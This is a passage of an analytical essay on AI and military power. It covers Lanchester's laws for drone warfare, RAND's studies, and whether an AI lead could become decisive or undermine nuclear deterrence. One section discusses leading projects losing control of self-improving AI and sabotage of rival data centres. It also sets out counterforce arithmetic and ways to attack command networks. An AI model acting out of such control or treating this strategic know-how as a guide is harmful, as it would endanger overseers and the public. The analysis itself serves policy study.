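Production matters because a follower with worse drones may have more of them. NDTV's *America's Battlefield Dominance Is Under Serious Threat*, an opinion column, puts the US Army's purchases at 50,000 drones a year, rising to 340,000 in 2027, and Ukraine's output at four million. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how far numbers can make up for quality.

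Let x be the number of the leader's drones still fighting and y the number of the follower's. Each of the leader's drones destroys a enemy drones per hour, and each of the follower's destroys b. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

dx/dt = −b × y

dy/dt = −a × x

Multiplying the first equation by 2ax gives the rate at which ax² changes, which is −2abxy. Multiplying the second by 2by gives the same rate for by². Because the two quantities fall equally fast, the difference between them,

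ax² − by²

stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, the follower runs out of drones first, and if it is negative, the leader does. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

Suppose the leader has 100 drones, each four times as effective as the follower's. Its strength is 4 × 100², or 40,000. The follower matches this with 200 drones, since 200² is also 40,000, so doubling the number of drones offsets a fourfold advantage in effectiveness. With 250 drones, the follower wins and has 150 left.

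Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. Greater effectiveness only adds firepower.

### When numbers count only once

The square law assumes that every drone can find an enemy, aim at it, and move on to another once it is destroyed. If the two sides can't see each other and fire into an area, a larger force also gives the enemy more to hit. Each side's losses then depend on both numbers:

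dx/dt = −b × x × y

dy/dt = −a × x × y

In this case ax − by stays constant, so strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers rather than by their square. This is Lanchester's linear law. It also applies when units fight one-on-one, for example in a narrow pass, because the rest of the larger force has to wait.

| Leader's advantage per drone | Numbers needed under the square law | Numbers needed under the linear law |
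|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 25 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Real battles generally fit neither law closely. Units arrive at different times, commanders retreat before losing everything, and not every weapon can reach the enemy. AI could also change which law fits better. Better sensors and target recognition would move a battle closer to the square law and make numbers more valuable, while good camouflage and decoys would bring it closer to the linear law.

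### RAND's comparison of drones and jets

Burdette and six co-authors used the square law in their January 2026 study for RAND, an American research organisation. They divided warfare into four competitions and asked how AI could change the balance in each: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They call the result a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment, so it does not forecast any particular war.

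ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* reports an example in which 300 excellent autonomous jets, each nine times as effective as an enemy aircraft, fight 950 cheaper drones. Each side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives 9 × 300², or 810,000, for the jets and 950², or 902,500, for the drones. The drones win with about 304 left. The jets destroy only about two drones for each jet lost because they are outnumbered.

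Under the linear law, the jets win instead. Their strength is 2,700 to the drones' 950, and they lose only about 106 aircraft. RAND's example therefore depends on nearly all the drones being able to find the jets and attack at the same time.

The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D. Three times as many P-51Ds as Me 262s would have offset it. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers think nine to one is probably about the best any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. One aircraft in one war is weak evidence for that limit, particularly for aircraft that don't need a human pilot.

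Their case is stronger on cost. They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so 950 of the drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. A side that relied on numbers used to need a larger budget to offset its lower quality, but here it could win while spending less.

Burdette and his co-authors conclude that quantity could gain a significant edge over quality, although the most sophisticated weapons will remain important. They expect AI to make forces easier to find, but also to help them hide by coordinating decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements. They think commanders will still do best by setting objectives and letting local units decide how to reach them, since each level knows things the other doesn't. They expect AI to help cyber defenders in the long term.

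These findings apply to a war in which neither side has a monopoly on advanced AI, so the study doesn't test what would happen if one side's AI were far ahead. It warns the United States against relying on an "unassailable AI first-mover advantage" and advises it to plan for opponents who adapt. According to ScienceBlog, the study concludes that the advantage may go to the side that manages the transition best, not the one with the cleverest algorithm.

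### When better AI outweighs numbers

At RAND's price ratio, the follower can buy 4.7 times as many aircraft as the leader on the same budget. Under the square law, that offsets a 22-fold advantage in effectiveness (4.7²), but under the linear law it offsets only a 4.7-fold one. Numbers would therefore make up for a nine-to-one advantage under the square law but not under the linear law. If better AI raised the advantage to 100 to one, the follower would need ten times as many aircraft under the square law, and would have to spend more than twice as much as the leader.

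A better model can help less with drones that attack once and explode. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the middle of those ranges, as many drones get through when 100 are sent with AI as when 500 are sent without it. One Ukrainian company sells the guidance modules for $300 each, so a follower can probably afford them too. If 70 percent of the follower's drones and 80 percent of the leader's reach their targets, the follower needs only 114 drones to match every 100 of the leader's. If the leader's guidance were perfect, the follower would still need only 143. These figures leave out that a better model could choose more valuable targets or hit them more precisely.

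The leader would gain much more if it could stop the follower's drones from working at all. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* explains that most drones in Ukraine in 2024 were remotely piloted and depended on a communications link. If the leader can jam that link everywhere, having ten times as many of these drones doesn't help the follower. But the follower may not need a better model to get around the jamming. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* describes how Russia did so by controlling drones through thin fibre-optic cables several miles long.

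Better coordination could also help the leader by letting it fight the follower's drones one group at a time. Suppose the leader has 100 drones and the follower has 200, but each of the leader's is twice as effective. If a side's strength is the effectiveness of each drone times the square of the number of drones, the follower is twice as strong when all of them fight at once, at 40,000 to 20,000. If the leader can split the follower's drones into two groups of 100, it beats the first group with about 71 drones left, which is just enough to match the second. If it can split them into three equal groups, it beats all three and has about 58 drones left.

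To prevent this, the follower needs AI good enough to keep its own drones together. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that swarms can restore the offensive in wars where sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass troops, provided an army has a clear plan for using them. The technology may not be ready. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, which sells the $300 guidance modules, called the state of swarming "overstated", and Steckler notes that swarms still need at least one human pilot.

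Even a force that wins almost every engagement can run out of ammunition. American defences have shot down most of the Shahed drones that Iran has launched, but each interceptor costs $4 million to $12 million, while a Shahed costs about $35,000. Iran can build about 114 drones for $4 million. According to the NDTV column, the United States has used about half its stock of Patriot interceptors since the war began in February 2026 and will need years to replace them. A better model that made every interceptor hit would make the stock last longer, but each drone would still use up at least one. Cheap interceptor drones, which Ukraine already uses, address the problem more directly.

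## How large a lead would be decisive

A follower can make up for a worse model with numbers, strong defences or quicker adoption, but not if the leader is too far ahead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

Few advantages are large enough to secure world domination. A state that could win any war over an island, or even destroy a rival, might still be unable to rule the world. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may require safety from every existing and future attack. It adds that the advantage needed depends on the situation, since a technology that could have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

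The argument that AI could bring such an advantage has four premises:

- One actor gets far ahead of everyone else in AI.
- It turns that lead into overwhelming military, economic or political means.
- Its rivals can neither copy its AI nor stop its project in time.
- It stays in control of its own AI systems.

If each of the four premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones above it are true, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about 6 percent. Nobody has measured these chances, but someone can find every premise likely and still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

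### Reaching a level or opening a gap

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two ways AI could be decisive, which require leads of different sizes. Reaching a certain level of AI might give its owner power over everyone with weaker AI, even AI just one level below. A lead of weeks could then be enough. Alternatively, dominance might require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. They think AI may improve too smoothly for any single level to be decisive.

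Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, seems at first to take the level-based view. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that those who have superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He accepts that a country can fall behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth aircraft and make up for it elsewhere, but argues that superintelligence would be different because it would supply billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians.

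But his claim that a lead of months could be decisive depends on that lead producing a large gap in capability. He expects AI to begin improving itself so quickly that a rival a few months behind could still have roughly human-level AI when the leader's was far beyond it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and is copied 10,000 times. Even if all this labour made AI development only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

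Suppose both sides' AI advances three levels a year and a decisive gap is 15 levels, or five years of progress. A leader seven months ahead has a gap of less than two levels. If its AI then takes over AI research and makes progress ten times faster, the leader gains 17.5 levels in the seven months before the follower's AI can do the same. In general, the lead needed is five years divided by the speed-up:

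| Speed-up once AI does the research | Lead needed for a 15-level gap |
|---|---|
| None | 5 years |
| 5 times | 1 year |
| 10 times | 6 months |
| 20 times | 3 months |

The levels are invented, and nobody knows how many would make a lead decisive. The speed-up is also uncertain, because a million automated researchers would still share a limited number of chips for experiments. But anyone who thinks a lead of months would be decisive must believe in either a threshold or a speed-up of roughly this size.

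### A decisive lead without a sudden leap

Many people doubt that one AI project could suddenly leave all the others behind. They expect something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which trade and theft spread each advance. On this view, the frontrunner's rivals will always be only slightly less powerful, and they can form coalitions against it.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts this picture of gradual progress but argues that one actor could still dominate. By a soft takeoff he means a change like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argues by analogy with historical cases in which one nation's technological lead let it overpower others. If a 30-year lead was enough at the old pace, the equivalent lead would be three years at ten times the speed and less than four months at 100 times. The leading project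 could keep its lead partly by hoarding its innovations.

Faster progress can also shrink the lead itself, which weakens this argument. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals find 100 ideas a year, so they are about a year behind. If everyone becomes ten times as productive, the rivals can find those ideas in just over a month. The lead then shrinks by the same factor as the lead needed. To stay a year ahead, the leader would have to keep ten times as many secrets, which becomes much harder if leaks speed up too. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

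Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think gradual progress is unlikely to produce what they call a decisive military advantage. States that were falling behind would see the leader's dominance coming and could intervene long before it arrived. The benefits of AI would also spread across borders, and a state can remain competitive without being at the technological frontier. A leader could therefore achieve dominance slowly only if its rivals failed to respond effectively for years.

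### From better AI to overwhelming means

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. A leap in AI would not necessarily produce one. A model might become far better at designing weapons within a month, but its owner would still have to build them, and armed forces have often taken years to adopt new equipment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point to slow progress in robotics, which limits how quickly AI could run weapons factories.

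The political scientist James Fearon similarly argues, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm needs factories and thousands of small decisions, made by people who disagree and withhold information from one another. He adds that some things are unpredictable at any level of intelligence. If a general chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in private, an enemy's AI can't predict the target before the order goes out.

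Software is the main exception, because an attacker can use a new cyber capability almost at once. Fearon concedes that a state could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least briefly, if its AI could remove every enemy intrusion from its own systems and disable the enemy's communications and targeting. He doesn't know whether this is realistic.

Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of success. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, leaving rivals at the state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. A modest lead could plausibly give a state subnuclear dominance in one field, such as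 cyberattack, while leaving it far from a strategic monopoly.

### Theft and secrecy

A capable rival could also close most of a gap at once by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies could rule out such theft with fixes that take only a few months. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project, the secret American atomic bomb programme, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

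AI could also improve security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a leading project might use so many AI systems to find and fix security flaws that even a powerful state couldn't break in. The project could keep its best model private so that rivals couldn't learn from its outputs. Cutting its computers off from outside networks and watching its staff closely would make theft harder. But Katzke and Futerman warn that such measures are expensive and could drive away talented researchers.

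Rapid progress would make a stolen model go out of date sooner. At 30 levels a year, a model stolen a month ago would already be 2.5 levels behind. But the thief could use it for AI research and speed up its own progress. How fast the thief advanced would depend largely on its computing power, so the leader's advantage in chips might protect its lead better than secrecy would.

Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals can keep pace with the leader if their espionage works, but may attack if good security stops it.

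### Sabotage of a project nearing dominance

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on the project. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt its data or weaken the model during training. If that failed, the state could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat alone should deter states from seeking a monopoly.

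Sabotage can cancel a lead without destroying the leader's project, because it only has to delay the project by the length of the lead. One three-month delay cancels a three-month lead, but cancelling a five-year lead would take 20 such delays.

A leader could try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site before it was finished. The political scientist Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests spreading the work over several sites, including in allied countries, so that no single attack could stop it. This would make secrecy harder, because one closed site is easier to guard than many.

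The leader could also try to hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably fail, because rivals can monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Those signs may reveal a large project but not how capable its latest model is. A rival could therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was never close to dominance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could hold AI back permanently. Better algorithms don't depend on any one building, and developers may eventually train frontier models across many smaller sites. Past cyberattacks have also rarely done severe, targeted damage, even during wars. If leading projects became hard to hack, the remaining threat would be missile strikes, which could start a nuclear war.

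Rivals may also choose not to attack. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China lets the United States reach AGI first, steals what it can and concentrates on using the technology better. Sabotage would then delay the research China hoped to copy. He also notes that a state with AGI might attack to stop others from catching up. Such an attack could turn a short lead into a long one.

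### Staying in control

An actor that loses control of its AI doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage, however powerful the AI is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point against the idea that rapid self-improvement would let the leader win. The faster AI improves, the less time anyone has to test each new system before it helps to build the next. Katzke and Futerman add that methods for controlling one generation may not work on a far more capable one.

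Hendrycks and his co-authors consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people let AI research run itself at full speed with today's safeguards. Other experts are more optimistic, and nobody can test the claim safely. But the conflict between speed and control is a serious problem for the argument that a short lead can become decisive, because that would require very fast progress.

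A longer lead gives the leader more time to be careful. In the example with a tenfold speed-up, six months was enough to open a 15-level gap. A leader 12 months ahead could therefore spend six months on safety tests and still open that gap, while one seven months ahead could spend only a month. The leader can use its lead this way only if it knows how far behind its rivals are and can resist spending the whole lead on advancing.

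### The disagreement among RAND's contributors

Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND published in September 2025, disagree about how seriously to take the possibility that the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Two of the editors, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, had previously listed the sudden appearance of "decisive wonder weapons" among AGI's main security problems. Fearon considers this too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a preemptive attack. His main reason is the threat of nuclear retaliation, but he also doubts that AI could turn ideas into working forces quickly enough.

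Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects other states to stay close to the United States by default, partly because they can steal its models. But he thinks the strategic situation could change dramatically within weeks or months. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, worries more about the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another. She would treat AGI as shared infrastructure for predicting and managing crises rather than as a secret weapon for whoever gets it first.

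Fearon means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as AGI, so his scepticism doesn't come from assuming weak AI. The main question is how quickly intelligence can become usable force. He is persuasive about weapons that need factories and training, but less so about cyberattack, where he admits a brief advantage is possible.

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right. An exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* supports him. Participants' views on a first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a rival's AGI would bring a lasting advantage. An exercise can't show what real leaders would do, but a false belief that a lead is decisive could clearly start a war.

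### Withstanding a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy for a country that can't be sure of staying ahead. They warn against an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. Their plan aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, without trying to win it or limit the pace of AI development. It draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

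Rideout is an attempt to make any given lead less decisive. If capability doubles every four months, preparation that doubles the defender's advantage adds four months to the lead an attacker needs. If self-improving AI doubled its capability every month, the same preparation would add only one month. Resilience therefore helps most when progress is gradual, and would have to be very strong to protect a country against a sudden leap.

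Preparation could also reduce the temptation to strike first. A state that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres, and the rival has less reason to rush if it expects to gain less from leading. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of sabotage.

### Three leads compared

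A longer lead makes it easier to build overwhelming force and to stay in control of the AI, but it also requires keeping secrets for longer and gives rivals more time to attack. The table shows which premises leads of three months, one year and five years would plausibly satisfy. The entries are judgements that assume a decisive gap equals five years of progress at today's pace, and that both sides would make full use of their time.

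| Premise | Three months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is wide enough | Only if progress becomes about 20 times faster | Only if progress becomes about five times faster | Plausible at today's pace |
| The lead becomes overwhelming force | Unlikely, except perhaps through cyberattack | Possible through cyberattack, unlikely with new weapons | Plausible against a state without nuclear weapons |
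| Rivals can't copy the AI in time | Plausible with good security | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Rivals can't stop the project in time | Plausible if they get no warning | Doubtful | Unlikely if they expect to be dominated |
| The leader stays in control | Doubtful, because progress would have to be so fast | Uncertain, with some time for testing | More plausible, if the leader uses the time for safety |

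## Whether an AI lead can overcome nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the claim that power goes to whoever has the best AI. Russia's economy is about one-fifteenth the size of America's and its AI is far behind, yet the United States can't conquer Russia or choose its government, because Russia could destroy American cities in return. This protection depends on Russia's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons even after being attacked.

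A warhead's ability to destroy a city is an absolute capability, so a rival's better AI does not reduce it. But the warhead's chance of surviving until launch depends on how well the rival can find it. Katzke and Futerman therefore treat the ability to undermine nuclear deterrence as a condition for any decisive military advantage from AI.

In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discuss three ways a country that leads in AI could remove a rival's second-strike capability. The leading country could destroy all the rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, disable the network that carries launch orders, or intercept the missiles that survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help with each, but doubt that it will make a disarming attack reliable enough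 to attempt.

### Finding every weapon

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan for surface wakes, and underwater drones could follow any submarine they found.

Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most current drones can't operate for long. Some would have to operate in waters the follower controls. The follower could jam their sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home. It could also use underwater drones that imitate a submarine, as the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, suggests. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine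 may have failed.

China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to finding them, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. But the attacker still has to hit a moving target. Suppose a truck drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead lands ten minutes after the last sighting. If the truck can go in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That area grows with the square of both the truck's speed and the delay, so halving the delay shrinks it to a quarter.

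The follower can also hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or, in a crisis, attack the leader's satellites. None of these requires AI as good as the leader's.

### Disabling command and control

The American command network has more than 150 separate systems by Lalwani's count and more than 250 by the Modern War Institute's. They include satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to defeat such a network, and the hardest to assess. The American network is moving from analogue to digital technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026), and this may give hackers more to attack.

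An attacker would find it hard to rehearse a cyberattack on a nuclear command network. A test on the real network could look like the start of a war, and a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. Physical attacks are limited too, because some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

The follower can also prepare to retaliate without its leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a retaliatory strike if an attack cuts off the leadership. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, though a delay could give an attacker more time to find submarines and missile trucks.

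### Intercepting the surviving missiles

A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, missile defences must detect the launch, track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish them from decoys and hit them. AI could predict trajectories, speed up decisions and perhaps design lighter interceptors. But it would have to rely partly on a rival's missile tests to learn what decoys look like, and the rival can stage those tests to mislead it.

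The follower can usually add decoys more cheaply than the leader can add interceptors. It can also avoid missile defences with weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia is developing.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, puts the current American force at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If misses are independent, firing four interceptors at each warhead raises the chance of stopping it to 96 percent. But 44 interceptors then cover only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is 63 percent. Winter-Levy says Americans have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

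### The arithmetic of near-success

Suppose the follower has 200 warheads, and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, two survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
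| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Combining methods improves these odds. If a first strike destroys 99 percent of the warheads and missile defences stop 90 percent of the rest, only one warhead in 1,000 gets through, and the chance of escaping all retaliation rises from 13 to 82 percent. Pimpale therefore thinks missile defence is essential to any disarming strike.

In a real attack, failures to destroy warheads would not be independent, because many warheads share a submarine and one method of concealment could hide many weapons at once. In each row of the next table, every warhead has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, and an average of two survive.

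| How the failures are linked | Chance that none survives | What survives otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Not linked | 13% | Usually one to four warheads |
| Ten submarines carry 20 warheads each | 90% | At least 20 |
| One flaw in the attack spares the whole arsenal | 99% | All 200 |

Linked failures make complete success more likely, but they also make any failure much worse. The leader can't tell from the average which of these situations it faces, and it can't practise on the real target to find out. If there is a 5 percent chance that decoys have fooled the whole tracking system, the attack has at least a 5 percent chance of failing, however accurate its weapons are.

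Strategists also disagree about the value of destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. That difference would matter greatly once a nuclear war had begun, but it is a poor reason to start one. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes some optimists who go further than most academics and hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack, because a small probability of retaliation is enough.

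### Better accuracy and sensors

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argue that a disarming strike was becoming easier before recent advances in AI. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Lieber and Press (2016) argue that by the mid-1960s neither superpower could disarm the other, because there were too many targets and missiles were too inaccurate.

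Missiles have become much more accurate. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If misses are independent, a 99 percent chance of destroying one silo would have taken 49 of the older warheads but takes only two of the newer ones. For the same chance against each of 200 silos, an attacker would need 400 warheads instead of 9,800.

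Lieber and Press think better sensors are also making nuclear forces harder to hide. They point out that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Winter-Levy agrees that the United States was good at tracking them for a time, partly because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits, but says it could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal.

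In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. This objection does not affect the evidence about silos. A state that relies on silos can launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive, but this risks starting a war over a false alarm. Lieber and Press expect strong nuclear states to keep their forces safe, while weaker ones with small arsenals struggle to do so.

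### Cheaper weapons in the 2030s

AI could help an attacker more by making weapons cheaper than by finding individual submarines. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country far enough ahead in AI could then afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to find its rival's forces, and interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survive its attack. In his longer analysis, he suggests about 100,000 interceptors.

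Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an extra weapon with the cost of neutralising it. If the follower can build another missile for $1 million and the leader must spend $10 million to stop it, the follower can keep its deterrent by building more missiles. In his example, AI reverses this by cutting the interceptor's cost to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. But he forecasts a tenfold reduction, which would only make the two costs equal. Even then, the follower would keep its advantage if each missile carried decoys or took several interceptors to stop.

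Even a tenfold reduction in costs would be difficult. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on sales and administration. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require the remaining costs, which include materials, assembly and launches, to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

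Pimpale expects savings there too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings in defence, where regulation and security add to the paperwork. Neither point shows that the cost of a whole missile-defence system would fall tenfold.

Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would be most feasible in peacetime, because China and Russia then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and have only a handful of submarines at sea. But a rival that saw thousands of interceptors going into orbit would probably put its forces on alert and disperse them. He accepts that public preparations would give the rival time to respond, but argues that the leader's better AI would let it overcome each new countermeasure faster than the rival could invent the next.

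### How a threatened state could respond

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that AGI would necessarily break nuclear deterrence. They point out that nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards and not connected to a network through which an AI could hack them directly, but they accept that AI might be able to attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

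They also expect a state that felt threatened to find more dangerous ways to guarantee retaliation. As far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch in the United States, so the government might give others that authority in case an AI-guided drone killed the president. A state could also build a system that launched its missiles automatically unless someone regularly cancelled the launch.

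In the most extreme example, a weaker state threatens to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory. Missile defences could not stop this. However, forecasts of nuclear winter depend mainly on soot from burning cities, so an explosion in a remote place might not cause one.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that AGI will either leave nuclear deterrence intact, in which case winning the race does not let a country rule the world, or threaten deterrence and put everyone in danger. In the second case, the leader might still become dominant if it attacked successfully. But it would face the greatest danger before then, while its rival could still retaliate and had reason to fear losing that ability.

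### Fear of losing the deterrent

A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may act on that fear even if its forces are safe. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) distinguishes technological progress from beliefs about it. He argues that the less confident states are in their second-strike capability, the more likely they are to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

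The United States had a similar fear during the Cold War. Its land-based missiles carried about 2,200 warheads in the mid-1970s, and some intelligence analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that the danger to American forces was never real.

One response to such fears is to build more weapons. Lieber and Press (2023) report in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* that China was on course to double its deployed arsenal from about 350 to 700 warheads within a few years, and that the Pentagon expected at least 1,500 by 2035. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 1,500 warheads, an average of 15 would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 3.5 million.

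Other responses are more dangerous. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, warn that states worried about their command systems may reduce the number of steps needed to launch. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, notes the argument that smaller nuclear states have reason to use their weapons early in a crisis, before they lose them. Katzke and Futerman add that a state might attack its rival's data centres before the rival could build the AI it feared, hoping a limited strike would not lead to nuclear war.

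Fear may also not closely match the real danger, because states can't easily see how far a rival's AI has advanced. The Modern War Institute contrasts this with 1949, when American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. A follower might panic years too early. But if the leader's breakthrough were software for analysing data it already collected, the follower might not notice. Uncertainty could also restrain the leader, which couldn't be sure whether its AI had found the real submarines or good decoys.

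### How long the lead would have to last

Winter-Levy compares two speeds: how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage, and how fast the threatened state adapts. Suppose the leader needs B months to put its new forces in place. The follower begins its countermeasures L months after the leader starts, because it hasn't noticed or needs better AI first, and takes C months to complete them. The leader has a period of advantage only if

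L + C > B

and the period lasts L + C − B months.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to overcome nuclear deterrence. If the follower started seven months later, the current average lag for Chinese models, and needed 12 months for countermeasures, it would be ready five months before the leader finished even a two-year programme. If the follower instead had to spend four years building new submarines, a leader that finished in two years would have a 31-month advantage. Pimpale's argument therefore requires either a lead of several years or a follower that can't protect itself with quick measures such as decoys and dispersal.

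The leader could need much less time if it only had to improve its analysis of existing satellite data. A lead of months might then be enough to find the missile trucks, but probably not every submarine. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take the possibility of very rapid AI progress seriously, but they expect testing, military planning and political doubts to slow the leader down. A president who heard that an AI had located every Chinese weapon would still have to believe it, and then decide to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

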